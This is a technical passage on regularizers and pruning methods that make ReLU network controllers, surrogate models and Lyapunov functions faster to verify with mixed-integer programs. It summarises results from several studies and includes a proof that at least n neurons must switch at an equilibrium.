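A third remedy is a penalty whose slope does not vanish on wide intervals. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) tests several such penalties. A surrogate model is a network that stands in for a complicated function inside an optimisation problem. In these tests, the solver has to find the network's minimum over a box of inputs. This task is closer to a Lyapunov proof than image verification is, because one set of bounds has to hold for the entire domain.

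The bound-width penalty is the average of u − l over all hidden neurons. With interval arithmetic, a neuron's width is the sum of the widths of its inputs, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Widths therefore compound from layer to layer, so reducing them in early layers also reduces them in later ones. An unstable neuron's big-M constants are no larger in magnitude than its width, so the penalty tightens the relaxation even if the neuron remains unstable.

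The stability penalty averages each neuron's distance from being stable. This distance is the smaller of |l| and u for an unstable neuron with lower bound l and upper bound u, and zero for a stable one. A neuron with bounds −0.2 and 3 contributes 0.2, and training raises its lower bound. The penalty's slope is as large for bounds of −5 and 4.9 as for −0.5 and 0.49.

The third penalty measures how loose the LP relaxation is. For a fixed training input, the trainer minimises the network's output while letting every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. The penalty is the network's true output minus this minimum. For example, the neuron from the first section has l = −2 and u = 3, and its relaxation allows any output up to 1.2 when its input is 0. If the network's output is the negative of this neuron's output, the true value is 0 and the relaxed minimum is −1.2, so the penalty is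 1.2.

To lower the gap, the trainer needs to know how the relaxed minimum changes with each weight and bias. The LP solver already returns this information in its dual variables, which measure how fast the optimal value changes when the right-hand side of a constraint changes. For a neuron with bias b and dual variable ν:

- the slope with respect to b is ν
- the slope with respect to an incoming weight is ν times the relaxed value of the neuron that the weight comes from

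The trainer therefore does not have to differentiate through the solver. However, these formulas treat l and u as constants, even though both depend on the weights. Tsay shows that adding the bound-width penalty roughly compensates for this missing dependence, using one shared coefficient instead of a separate dual variable for each bound.

The test problems included three standard two-input functions, Himmelblau, Peaks and Ackley. The table gives results for Ackley, the hardest of the three, with five hidden layers of 25 neurons and the smallest penalty weight, 10⁻⁴. The first two columns of numbers are instead averages over all three functions, relative to training without a penalty.

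| Penalty | Training time | Test error | Unstable neurons, of 125 | Time for the MILP (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.00 | 125.0 | over 1,800 |
| RS loss | 2.2 | 1.01 | 124.5 | over 1,800 |
| Bound width | 2.5 | 0.78 | 99.3 | 470 |
| Stability | 3.0 | 0.80 | 101.2 | 492 |
| LP gap | 10.9 | 0.90 | 125.0 | 592 |
| Bound width + LP gap | 10.3 | 0.89 | 99.8 | 2.5 |

The MILP took 470 seconds with the bound-width penalty alone and 2.5 seconds with the combination, although both left almost the same number of unstable neurons. The LP-gap penalty alone removed no binary variables but still brought the solve time below the limit. Most of the improvement therefore does not show up in the number of binary variables.

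Heavier penalties gave further speedups but reduced accuracy. At ten times the weight, the bound-width penalty cut the time to 2.5 seconds without solving any linear programs during training, but average test error for networks of this depth rose to 1.75 times the baseline. The combination took 0.2 seconds, with 3.75 times the baseline error. At a hundred times the weight, its error was 43 times the baseline.

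The RS loss did poorly in these tests. In 50-neuron networks trained on Himmelblau, it left between 48.4 and 50 neurons unstable, depending on the weight given to the loss, while the bound-width penalty left between 13.2 and 39.3. The RS loss did better on Peaks, where it left as few as 40.2 unstable. Tsay suggests that a weaker gradient signal may explain the poor results, which fits the slopes calculated above.

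The comparison somewhat disadvantages the RS loss, because its average per neuron lies between −1 and 1. At the heaviest weight, 10⁻², it can therefore change the total loss by at most 0.02, while the bound-width penalty has no such limit. Test error stayed within about 10 per cent of the baseline, so the weight could have been increased. That could help neurons with small slopes, but not those whose slopes round to zero.

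Tsay also tested networks that predict the cost of serving random customer demand from a chosen set of warehouses. With 50 possible sites and five hidden layers, the bound-width penalty at weight 10⁻² cut the MILP time from 702 seconds to under one second and left about 20 of 125 neurons unstable. Prediction error fell slightly, whereas the same weight raised error elevenfold for networks of this depth on the three benchmark functions. A weight that works for one problem can therefore be much too large for another.

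A penalty can also make the MILP easier to solve by making the network less accurate. On the warehouse problem, the combined penalty at 10⁻² raised prediction error from about 3 to 23 in the two deeper architectures. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from image classification. Its baseline verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled every image for a network with 107,496 ReLU neurons trained to be easy to verify, but left half the images undecided for an ordinary network with 500. However, the larger network classified only 29 per cent of images correctly. Comparisons of solving times therefore mean little unless the networks perform about equally well.

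### Changing biases directly, and sampling instead of bounding

Penalties act on neurons only through the training loss. In *Training for Verification*, Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024) also try two methods that change neurons directly. One of them, Bias Shaping, shifts the biases of unstable neurons that are close to being stable. A neuron with bounds of −0.2 and 2.2 becomes always active if its bias rises by 0.2. This changes its output by at most 0.2 for any input, and further training can compensate. A neuron with bounds of −5 and 5 would need a shift of 5, which could change the network's behaviour a great deal. The method therefore treats only a set percentage of neurons at a time, starting with those closest to stability, and skips neurons beyond a distance threshold.

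Stable Pruning uses the same ranking but removes the neurons. In an example from Xu and colleagues, it removes a neuron with bounds of −0.2 and 2.2, which is active for most inputs. Removing it changes the network more than shifting its bias by 0.2 would, so this method relies more on later training to compensate.

Xu and colleagues combined these two methods and the RS loss with six ways of estimating whether a neuron is stable. Two use samples, either the training examples or random points near them. The other four compute bounds, by plain interval arithmetic or by tighter but slower methods. Samples can miss the inputs that make a neuron switch, so an unstable neuron may look stable, while loose bounds can make a stable neuron look unstable. Neither error invalidates the final proof, because the verifier computes its own bounds.

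The study tested all 18 combinations with three verifiers on robustness problems. The verifiers solved up to five times as many problems and ran up to 14 times as fast, with no loss of test accuracy or increase in training time. Accepting a modest loss of accuracy gave larger gains. These figures are maxima over many combinations of training method, verifier and network, so they don't show what gain to expect from any one combination.

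*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses samples alone. For each training input, the trainer searches nearby for a second input that makes the neurons behave as differently as possible, then penalises the difference. It compares the two lists of pre-activations in each layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists are proportional to each other. Counting the neurons whose pre-activations change sign would be ideal, but that count has no useful gradient. The penalty gives small layers more weight, because limiting large layers would reduce expressive power more.

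Liu and colleagues object that the RS loss depends on bounds that change with the size of the verified region. They report that, on digits, clothing images and photographs, verification was up to 450 per cent faster and their networks stayed easy to verify as the region grew, unlike networks trained with the other methods they tested.

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on a layer's overall scale, so wide ranges don't make its gradient vanish as they do for the RS loss. But it can stay close to 1 even when a neuron with small pre-activations switches. If two neurons have pre-activations of 10 and 0.1 at one input and 10 and −0.1 at the other, the second neuron switches but the similarity is 0.9998.

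### Using these penalties in a closed loop

Some parts of training should take less computation for controllers than for classifiers. Training a classifier requires separate bounds around every image in a batch, whereas a controller is verified over one box and needs one set of bounds per update. The memory problem that Xiao and colleagues had with improved interval arithmetic should therefore largely disappear. The LP-gap penalty would still require solving linear programs throughout training, but Tsay found that one per batch can be enough. The penalty's extra computation is easier to justify when solving the MILPs takes most of the running time, as it does in the training loop of Dai and colleagues.

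Neurons in the Lyapunov network's second copy are harder to keep always on or always off. Interval bounds are likely to be loosest there, so the RS loss is most likely to have no gradient for these neurons. A penalty on bound width still has a gradient, which can pass back through the earlier networks to the controller. The penalty would therefore favour controllers that lead to a narrower computed range of next states, which may or may not suit the task.

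Rescaling a neuron can also lower every penalty based on bounds without making the neuron more stable. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 0.1 and its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. If the neuron's bounds were −5 and 5, they shrink to −0.5 and 0.5, its RS loss drops from 1.00 to −0.64, and its bound-width and stability penalties fall tenfold. But its relaxation has the same effect on the output as before. Tsay's networks did end up with fewer unstable neurons, so training did not lower the penalties through rescaling alone. Rescaling does not change the LP gap, because the gap measures looseness at the network's output.

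Scaling down the Lyapunov function V is a second loophole, and it also affects the LP gap. If V satisfies the positivity and decrease conditions, so does V multiplied by 0.001. This scaling reduces the widths and the gap without making the proof any easier. It also shrinks every violation a thousandfold, so a real violation could fall below the solver's fixed tolerance of about 10⁻⁶. Training that penalises widths or gaps in the Lyapunov network should therefore fix the scale of V, for example by requiring its smallest value on the boundary of the box to be 1.

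## Why can't every neuron be made stable around an equilibrium?

With enough weight, the penalties in the last section would push every neuron towards being always on or always off. A classifier can tolerate many such neurons because each image has its own small box, but a stability proof covers all states in one box around the equilibrium. If all of a controller's neurons stay on or off throughout that box, the controller is affine there, which may not be good enough. The neurons of a piecewise-linear Lyapunov function can't all be stable in this way, because at least n of them must switch at the equilibrium, where n is the number of state variables.

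### How the size of the box affects the neurons

Let x be the deviation from the equilibrium, and take a box in which every |xᵢ| is at most r. A first-layer neuron has the input w·x + b. Interval arithmetic, which is exact in the first layer, gives this input a range from b − r·Σ|wᵢ| to b + r·Σ|wᵢ|, so the neuron is unstable exactly when

|b| < r·Σ|wᵢ|

Xiao and colleagues use the same quantity, with ε in place of r, to bound how much a linear network's output can change when each pixel changes by up to ε.

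The right-hand side grows in proportion to r, so a larger box can make a stable neuron unstable but never the reverse. A neuron with zero bias is unstable in every box, however small. If the box has different half-widths rᵢ, the condition becomes |b| < Σrᵢ|wᵢ|. In the small pendulum box of Dai and colleagues, the half-widths are 0.63 radians and 1 radian per second, so a neuron with a weight of 1 on both variables is unstable if |b| is below 1.63. With a bias of 4, this neuron is stable in the small box but unstable in their full box, where the threshold is 8.14. Deeper neurons have no simple formula, but enlarging the box can only widen the range of their inputs too.

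For a fixed network, the number of unstable neurons can't fall as the box grows. Xiao and colleagues found fewer unstable neurons at larger ε in digit classifiers trained without the RS loss, but they trained a different network for each ε, against attacks of that strength.

Training and verification take longer on larger boxes in practice. For the 2D quadrotor, Dai and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a small box and a day on one 5 to 10 times as wide in each direction. However, a larger box also makes the control task itself harder, and no published comparison isolates the effect of unstable neurons.

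Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, avoid a MILP by listing every piece of the box on which the Lyapunov network is affine and checking each one. For a two-state polynomial system, they stretched the box tenfold in one direction. The number of pieces rose from 73 to 246 and the total time from 8.3 to 19 seconds, but they also doubled the network's width. FOSSIL, one of the tools they compared, took 11.6 seconds on the smaller box and failed to finish within an hour on the larger one.

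### What remains of a controller without unstable neurons

If every controller neuron is stable over the box, each layer is an affine function there, and so is the whole network. Since Dai and colleagues construct their controller to output the equilibrium command u* at x*, its raw command would be

u* + K(x − x*)

with one fixed matrix K for the whole box. Engineers can compute such a matrix without any network. The standard method is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands for a linear model. The neural network would then be only a different way of finding K.

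With k unstable neurons, the raw command can have up to 2ᵏ affine pieces. Dai and colleagues use four controller neurons for the pendulum, which gives at most 16 pieces, and making one neuron stable halves that maximum.

An affine controller can stabilise a system, so the controller's neurons don't have to switch around an equilibrium. The Lyapunov function can't be affine there, so some of its neurons must switch.

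### The lower bound of n switching neurons

Suppose V is a ReLU network, possibly with 1-norm terms added, the equilibrium x* lies in the interior of the verified region, V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state. A neuron is *switching* if its input takes both signs in every neighbourhood of x*. An entry of the 1-norm counts as a neuron because it also has a kink at zero and outputs zero there. The following derivation shows that V has at least n switching neurons.

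1. Every non-switching neuron is affine close enough to x*. Either its input is nonzero at x* and keeps its sign nearby, or its input is zero at x* but never crosses to the other sign nearby.
2. Order the switching neurons by depth. The first one receives its input only from non-switching neurons, so that input is an affine function of the state near x*, and it is zero at x*. Setting it to zero removes one dimension and leaves a flat set of states through x* with n − 1 dimensions. The neuron outputs zero everywhere on this set.
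3. On this set, the input of the next switching neuron is affine too, because the first one contributes nothing. Setting it to zero removes at most one more dimension. The same step works for each remaining switching neuron.
4. If there are fewer than n switching neurons, at least one direction remains along which they all output zero. Everything else is affine, so V is linear along this direction near x* and passes through zero. If its slope is nonzero, V is negative on one side of x*. If its slope is zero, V is zero at states other than x*. Both violate positivity.

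For example, V = |x₁ + x₂| has two state variables but only one kink, and it is zero everywhere along the line x₂ = −x₁. Adding a linear term such as 0.1(x₁ − x₂) gives V a slope along that line but makes V negative on one half of the line.

Because a neuron's input depends only on earlier layers, the argument covers networks of any depth. It also covers leaky ReLUs, which output zero when their input is zero. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that a positive V must have the equilibrium at a corner of its affine pieces, which leads to the same number. A corner in the interior of an n-dimensional region needs at least n flat faces, and each neuron can supply only one face within a piece.

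Tighter bounds can't make these n neurons stable, because their inputs take both signs. A penalty can only shrink their weights, so a trainer should exempt n neurons from it or supply the kinks another way. The 1-norm term that Dai and colleagues add to keep V positive always supplies these n kinks, because R needs at least n rows to have full column rank. A regularizer could then make every neuron of the Lyapunov network stable without violating the lower bound. V would be a 1-norm plus a linear term, and for the pendulum all its sub-level sets near the equilibrium would have only four sides.

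The binary variables that the lower bound requires add little to the solving time for these systems. With redundant variables removed, the 1-norm needs only 2 binary variables for the pendulum, 6 for the 2D quadrotor and 12 for the 3D quadrotor. If nothing else in the loop switched, the solver would have at most 4, 64 and 4,096 cases to check, respectively. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from the kinks that V and the controller need beyond this minimum.

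### How many more kinks V needs in practice

In *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis*, Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026) build V as the maximum of several linear functions minus the maximum of several others, all of them zero at the equilibrium. Since max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a), a maximum of k terms takes k − 1 ReLU neurons. For an inverted pendulum with two state variables, they use the maximum of three terms minus the maximum of two, which takes three neurons, one more than the lower bound. For a spring-mounted mass with three state variables and a saturating controller, V takes four neurons, again one more than the bound. A system with four state variables took nine terms, or eight neurons, although fewer might have been enough.

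These results concern small regions and dynamics that Wayment and colleagues represented with ReLU networks. No formula in n can give a number of pieces that is always enough. Ahmadi and Jungers (2015), in *Lower Bounds on Complexity of Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems*, study systems that can switch arbitrarily between two linear laws of motion. They show that for any number d, some stable systems of this kind have no Lyapunov function whose sub-level sets are polytopes with at most d facets, even when the number of state variables is fixed. A closed loop with one fixed controller doesn't switch arbitrarily, so it may well be easier.

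Training may also work better with more switching neurons than the minimum. Yarbrough and colleagues set every first-layer bias to zero, which puts every kink in that layer at the equilibrium. They report that this converged faster and more reliably than zeroing only n biases. In their two-state networks with eight first-layer neurons, all eight switch at the equilibrium, although two would satisfy the lower bound. Their verifier enumerates linear pieces and uses no binary variables, but in a MILP the six extra neurons could add six binary variables to each copy of V.

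Zero biases also restrict the shape of V. In an example from Yarbrough and colleagues, a single layer of eight neurons divides a two-dimensional box into 16 pieces, as eight lines through one point do. Eight lines in general position can produce 37 pieces. *Stability Analysis of Switched Linear Systems with Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) points out that V is positively homogeneous if the biases are zero in every layer, so doubling x doubles V(x). Enlarging the box then adds no unstable neurons, because any neuron that switches already does so at the equilibrium.

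### Where the lower bound does not apply

A quadratic Lyapunov function needs no kinks, because it has zero slope at the equilibrium and curves upwards in every direction. But adding a quadratic term α‖x‖² to a ReLU network does not always make the sum positive around the equilibrium. If the network has a nonzero slope g there, the sum g·x + α‖x‖² is negative close to the equilibrium on one side, where the linear term outweighs the squared one. *Lyapunov-Net* (2021) avoids this by adding α‖x‖ or α‖x‖² to a network term that is never negative.

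Some systems have no quadratic Lyapunov function. *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples* (2022) describes a damped oscillator with piecewise linear dynamics that has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree but does have a polyhedral one, which is a maximum of finitely many linear functions. The paper also shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether a polyhedral Lyapunov function with a given number of pieces exists.

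The bound also holds only if the region surrounds the equilibrium. On the interval from 0.1 to 2, for example, |x| equals x and has no kink. Splitting the region into cells can therefore remove binary variables from every cell that does not contain the equilibrium. Yarbrough and colleagues exclude all states within 10⁻⁶ of the equilibrium from the decrease check because of rounding errors, but this does not have the same effect because the rest of the box still surrounds the equilibrium.

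If the equilibrium is a corner of the box, V may need no kinks either. Wayment et al. and Yarbrough et al. both test an epidemic model whose state variables are the infected shares of several groups, each between 0 and 1. In the versions where the disease dies out, the equilibrium is the corner with no infections. The sum x₁ + … + xₙ is zero at that corner and positive everywhere else in the box. The same is true of any weighted sum with positive weights, and if the linearised model is stable, some such sum also decreases along every trajectory, so it is a Lyapunov function with no kinks. Both groups handle this model with up to ten state variables, but that is weak evidence that their methods would work for machines, whose equilibrium usually lies inside the box.

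### Two controllers with equally strong certificates

A system with a single state variable shows what a controller can lose when its proof needs no binary variables. Let the next state be

x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with |u| ≤ 1

Without control, x grows by 20 per cent per step. The example uses V = |x|, the region from −2 to 2, and the controller u = −kx, clamped at the limits.

With a gain k of 0.5, the raw command lies between −1 and 1 throughout the region, so the clamp never takes effect. Both of its ReLUs are stable and need no binary variables. The next state is 0.7x, so V shrinks to 0.7 times its previous value at each step.

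With a gain of 1.2, the raw command lies between −2.4 and 2.4. The clamp takes effect when |x| exceeds 0.83, so both of its ReLUs are unstable and each needs a binary variable. For |x| up to 0.83, the next state is exactly 0. For larger positive x, it is 1.2x − 1, which is (1.2 − 1/x) times the present state. This factor reaches its maximum of 0.7 at the edge of the region.

Starting from 2, the smaller gain gives the states 2, 1.4, 0.98 and 0.69, while the larger one gives 2, 1.4, 0.68 and 0. But both controllers satisfy the decrease condition with ε₂ of at most 0.3, and V certifies the same region of attraction for both. No controller could achieve a larger ε₂, because even the strongest allowed command only moves the state from 2 to 1.4 in one step.

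The certificates are therefore equally strong even though the larger gain gives a faster controller, because the decrease condition measures only the worst factor in the region. A penalty on the clamp's unstable ReLUs would favour the smaller gain, and the loss of speed would not show up in the proof. Someone training a controller this way has to measure performance separately, for example by adding up |x| along the trajectory from 2, which gives 6.67 for the smaller gain and 4.08 for the larger one.

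The difference grows as the region gets larger. On the region from −4 to 4, a linear controller avoids the clamp only if its gain is at most 0.25.

| Region | Gain | Binary variables for the clamp | Worst factor per step | Steps from the edge to within 0.01 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 | 15 |
| −2 to 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.70 | 3 |
| −4 to 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.95 | 117 |
| −4 to 4 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.95 | 9 |

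On a region from −0.8 to 0.8, the gain of 1.2 would not need the two binary variables either, because the raw command would never exceed 0.96.

Even the controller with a gain of 0.5 needs one binary variable, the lower bound for n = 1, to encode the sign of the next state in V(x⁺) = |x⁺|. The next state lies between −1.4 and 1.4, so the LP relaxation allows |x⁺| to be as large as 1.4 even when x = 0. The first linear program therefore gives a possible violation of 1.4 at the equilibrium, and the solver has to split on the sign of x⁺. The relaxation is exact within each half, which completes the proof.

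### When a kink is worth its binary variable

Input limits are one good reason to use a nonlinear controller, as the example shows. Dai and colleagues attribute part of their quadrotor controller's advantage over LQR to training that accounted for these limits.

A large region can also call for a nonlinear controller, because the system is less linear over it. The torque that gravity exerts on an inverted pendulum is proportional to the sine of its angle from upright. A linear law that cancels this torque near upright overestimates it by 7 per cent at 36 degrees, the edge of the small box of Dai and colleagues, and by 57 per cent at 90 degrees. When the pendulum hangs straight down, gravity exerts no torque, but the linear law still applies about three times the torque that gravity exerts at 90 degrees. An affine controller may therefore be adequate for the small box but waste torque or be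 infeasible for the full one.

Trained networks are usually larger than they need to be, so arguably many of their neurons can become linear with little loss of accuracy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is why the RS loss barely reduced accuracy on digits. They also replaced ReLUs directly. If fewer than 10 per cent of the training images activated a neuron, they set its output to zero, and if fewer than 10 per cent left it inactive, they replaced it with the identity function. This lowered test accuracy only from 98.99 to 98.94 per cent.

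*Linearity Grafting* (2022) takes unstable neurons that contribute little, replaces them with linear functions ax + b, and trains a and b. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) proves that replacing unstable ReLUs with linear functions of slope at most 1 tightens the bound on how fast the output can change near an input.

These replacements are better evidence for control than the RS results because they apply to every input, just as a neuron that is stable over the whole state box is linear for every state. But the networks were image classifiers, with far more neurons than most verified controllers have. The pendulum controller of Dai and colleagues has only four, so it may have no spare capacity. Even among classifiers, spare capacity depends on the task. Xiao and colleagues suspect that a robust classifier for photographs needs more unstable neurons than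 one for digits.

How often a neuron is active is also a poor guide to its importance in a controller, because trajectories spend most of their time near the equilibrium. Starting from x = 2 with a gain of 1.2, the scalar system is at its input limit only for the first two steps. In a training set of 50-step trajectories, a neuron active only in those two steps would be active on 4 per cent of the samples, and the 10 per cent rule would remove it. Sampling states evenly from the whole box would make this mistake less likely, since |x| exceeds 0.83 in more than half of the box.

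## Does pruning weights or neurons speed up the verifier?

Pruning a trained network, by setting some weights to zero or deleting whole neurons, usually makes the mixed-integer program faster to solve, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. However, the measurements below come from image classifiers and surrogate models, most far larger than the controllers people verify. Pruning a controller also changes the closed loop, so an earlier stability proof no longer applies.

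### What deleting a weight changes

Suppose a layer has three neurons and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and a trainer sets every weight of magnitude 0.5 or less to zero.

| Neuron's input before | Bounds | Neuron's input after | Bounds | Binary variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 | −2 to 3 | 2x₁ + 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 | still needed |
| x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.3 | x₁ + 1.1 | 0.1 to 2.1 | no longer needed |
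| 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | no longer needed |

Deleting a weight removes a term from a linear constraint. Pruning reduced the layer from six such terms to two, so each linear program takes less work to solve. But shorter constraints alone don't reduce the number of cases the solver may have to check.

Deleting weights also tightens the bounds. The neuron with input 2x₁ + 0.5 is still unstable, but the gap in its relaxation at an input of zero shrinks from 1.2 to 0.94. The smaller gap helps the solver discard cases earlier.

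A binary variable disappears only if its neuron becomes stable or is removed from the network. The neuron with input x₁ + 1.1 is now always active. The last neuron has no incoming weights left, so it always outputs 0.05. The trainer can multiply 0.05 by each outgoing weight, add the results to the next layer's biases and delete the neuron. The layer now has one binary variable instead of three, and at most two cases instead of eight.

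If the weight had been 0.0005 instead of 0.5, deleting it would have shortened the constraint just as much but moved the bounds by only 0.0005. The benefit of pruning therefore depends on which weights it removes as well as how many.

### L1 regularization and magnitude pruning

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values. It does less damage if training has already pushed many weights close to zero. L1 regularization pushes them there by adding a multiple of the sum of the absolute weights to the training loss. The slope of this penalty stays the same as a weight shrinks, so it can push the weight all the way to zero. The slope of an L2 penalty, which sums squared weights, shrinks with the weight.

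L1 regularization also narrows bounds directly, because the width of a first-layer neuron's interval grows with the sum of its absolute weights.

Xiao and colleagues tested these methods on digit classifiers in 2018, adding one method at a time. They started with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. They then added L1 regularization, pruned all weights below 0.001, and finally applied ReLU pruning, which replaces rarely active and rarely inactive neurons using the 10 per cent rule from the previous section. Build time is the time taken to compute bounds and set up the MILP.

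| Training method | Unstable neurons | Build time (s) | Solve time (s) | Provable accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,518 | 651 | 2,970 | 19.00 | 99.17 |
| + L1 regularization | 505 | 79 | 22.0 | 82.17 | 99.00 |
| + small-weight pruning | 503 | 19 | 11.7 | 89.13 | 98.99 |
| + ReLU pruning | 278 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 91.58 | 98.94 |

The first row isn't comparable with the others. The solver had 3,600 seconds per image for that network and was run on 100 images, while the other networks had a limit of 120 seconds and were tested on 10,000. An image that runs out of time is counted at the full limit, so the first average could not have exceeded 120 seconds under the shorter limit. The drop from 2,970 to 22.0 seconds therefore partly reflects the change of limit. The lower averages also include images the solver didn't finish. With L1 regularization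 alone, about 14 per cent of images ran out of time, and they account for roughly 17 of the 22.0 seconds.

L1 regularization removed two thirds of the unstable neurons. Small-weight pruning removed almost none, yet it halved the solving time and cut the build time to a quarter. Weights below 0.001 barely affect the bounds, so most of this gain probably comes from shorter constraints. ReLU pruning removed nearly half of the remaining unstable neurons and nearly halved the solving time again.

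### Removing whole neurons

Magnitude pruning spreads zeros across the network, so many neurons keep a few nonzero weights and still need their binary variables. Structured pruning removes whole neurons. A simple version deletes the neurons whose incoming weights have the smallest sum of absolute values. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) instead prunes by the learned factor that batch normalization uses to rescale each neuron's signal. It applies an L1 penalty to these factors during training to push those of dispensable neurons towards zero.

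Cacciola, Frangioni and Lodi (2023), in *Structured Pruning of Neural Networks for Constraints Learning*, use Structured Perspective Regularization (SPR), a penalty that comes from *Deep Neural Networks pruning via the Structured Perspective Regularization* (2022). The derivation treats pruning as a mixed-integer problem. Each neuron gets a variable y that is 1 if the neuron stays and 0 if it goes, and no incoming weight may exceed M·y in size, where M is a constant. Letting y take fractional values gives a penalty on the neuron's vector of incoming weights W:

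z(W) = the minimum of α‖W‖²/y + (1 − α)y over all y between ‖W‖∞/M and 1

Here ‖W‖ is the length of the vector, ‖W‖∞ is the largest absolute value among its entries, and α is a tunable number between 0 and 1. Cacciola and colleagues give the minimum as a formula with three cases, which avoids a search for y during training.

A neuron with weights 0.3 and 0.4 has length 0.5. With α = 0.5 and M = 1, the best y is 0.5, and the penalty is also 0.5. Halving both weights halves the penalty, so its slope doesn't decrease as the neuron shrinks. This resembles L1 regularization, except that the penalty acts on the whole vector and can bring all of its weights to zero together. For a neuron longer than 1, the best y is 1 and the penalty is 0.5‖W‖² + 0.5. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, so the penalty has the same effect on training as an ordinary L2 penalty.

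Cacciola and colleagues trained digit classifiers with this penalty for 50 passes over the data. They then deleted each neuron whose weights were all below a threshold and fine-tuned the rest for 10 passes without the penalty. The solver had 1,800 seconds to look for a small change to an image that would make the network misclassify it. The table shows the range over three runs and the average accuracy.

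| Hidden layers | Neurons before | Neurons after | Solve time before (s) | Solve time after (s) | Accuracy before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 50 | 100 | 72–82 | 8–21 | 2–4 | 97.42 → 97.66 |
| 2 × 100 | 200 | 141–149 | 35–39 | 16–18 | 97.90 → 98.04 |
| 2 × 200 | 400 | 199–201 | 782 to over 1,800 | 19–28 | 98.04 → 98.04 |
| 6 × 100 | 600 | 302–357 | 475 to over 1,800 | 44–231 | 97.68 → 97.40 |

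Removing neurons doesn't always shrink the solver's search tree. For the networks with two layers of 100 neurons, pruning removed more than a quarter of the neurons, but the solver explored about 3,000 nodes both before and after. The time still halved because each node took less work. For the networks with two layers of 200, the tree shrank from between 59,000 and 425,000 nodes to between 3,000 and 3,600.

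Cacciola and colleagues argue that structured pruning, which removes whole neurons, suits mixed-integer programs better than deleting single weights. It removes binary variables and leaves a smaller, ordinary network. The solver Gurobi can detect that network's structure and use it to tighten bounds. They expect the scattered zeros left by deleting single weights to prevent Gurobi from doing this, but their experiments didn't include weight pruning.

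### A benchmark of 1,040 networks

*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* compares weight pruning, neuron pruning by weight size, and neuron pruning with SPR. It covers 960 pruned networks and 80 unpruned ones for comparison. Of these 1,040 trained surrogates, 780 approximate Peaks, the two-input test function from the section on regularizers, and 260 approximate a chemical plant that makes hydrogen. The solver had to find the minimum of Peaks or the plant settings that yield the highest share of hydrogen.

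The networks had between about 10,000 and 200,000 parameters. Those for Peaks came in three shapes, from two wide layers to 20 narrow ones. Each round of pruning removed a quarter of the remaining weights or neurons, with retraining between rounds and fine-tuning at the end. Two solvers, the commercial Gurobi and the open-source HiGHS, then ran for up to two hours on each problem.

Pruning sped up verification by one to four orders of magnitude. On Peaks, it sped up Gurobi by one to three orders of magnitude even for the smallest networks. Verification of many larger networks timed out unless they were heavily pruned. The table shows how much pruning Gurobi needed to solve the largest Peaks networks, and how many binary variables the mildest pruning removed from the smallest and largest networks. The percentages refer to weights for weight pruning and to neurons for the other two methods.

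| Method | Mildest pruning tested | Binary variables this removed | Pruning needed for the largest networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 80% | 13–32% | 99% |
| Neuron pruning | 60% | 56–61% | 80% |
| Neuron pruning with SPR | 60% | 63–74% | 60% |

These figures seem to support Cacciola and colleagues, but they leave out accuracy. Large networks could often lose nearly all their weights with a moderate drop in accuracy. On Peaks, most of the best compromises between accuracy and solving time came from weight pruning or SPR, and on the plant most came from weight pruning alone. Weight pruning is therefore worth considering if the network can lose enough weights and still perform its task.

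HiGHS showed the same overall trends, although Gurobi was faster on the largest problems. For the smallest plant networks, pruning made Gurobi about 10 times faster and HiGHS up to about 100 times faster.

In preliminary tests on Peaks with weight pruning, an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 10⁻⁴ raised the median error by 8.4 percentage points, while an L2 penalty with the same coefficient raised it by only 0.5. L1 regularization worked well for Xiao and colleagues' classifiers, however, so neither penalty is a safe default for a new task.

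According to the benchmark, much of the speedup also comes from tighter bounds. Deleting a weight removes one contribution to the width of its neuron's interval, and interval arithmetic carries the reduction forward through the layers. In the largest 20-layer networks, the average width was about 10¹⁰ before pruning, and SPR cut it by up to ten orders of magnitude at its mildest setting.

A proposition in the paper states that deleting weights, with the others held fixed, never widens any interval. Its proof assumes that each new interval lies inside the old one. This is true if the input to every deleted weight has a range that includes zero, but it can fail otherwise. For example, a neuron with input −2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, where x₁ lies between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1, has bounds −4.5 and −1.5, so it is always off. Deleting the weight on x₁ leaves x₂ − 0.5, with bounds −0.5 and 0.5. The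 interval is narrower, but the neuron is now unstable and needs a binary variable. Its output was always 0 but now varies, which can widen intervals in the next layer.

If a controller's state is measured as a deviation from the equilibrium, this problem arises only for weights that carry the output of an always-active neuron. A trainer can avoid it by adding the midpoint of the deleted term's range to the bias. In the example, the midpoint for −2x₁ is −3, so the neuron's input becomes x₂ − 3.5 and the neuron stays off.

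Retraining can widen the bounds again, because it changes the remaining weights. In the benchmark, the average widths still fell steadily as pruning increased.

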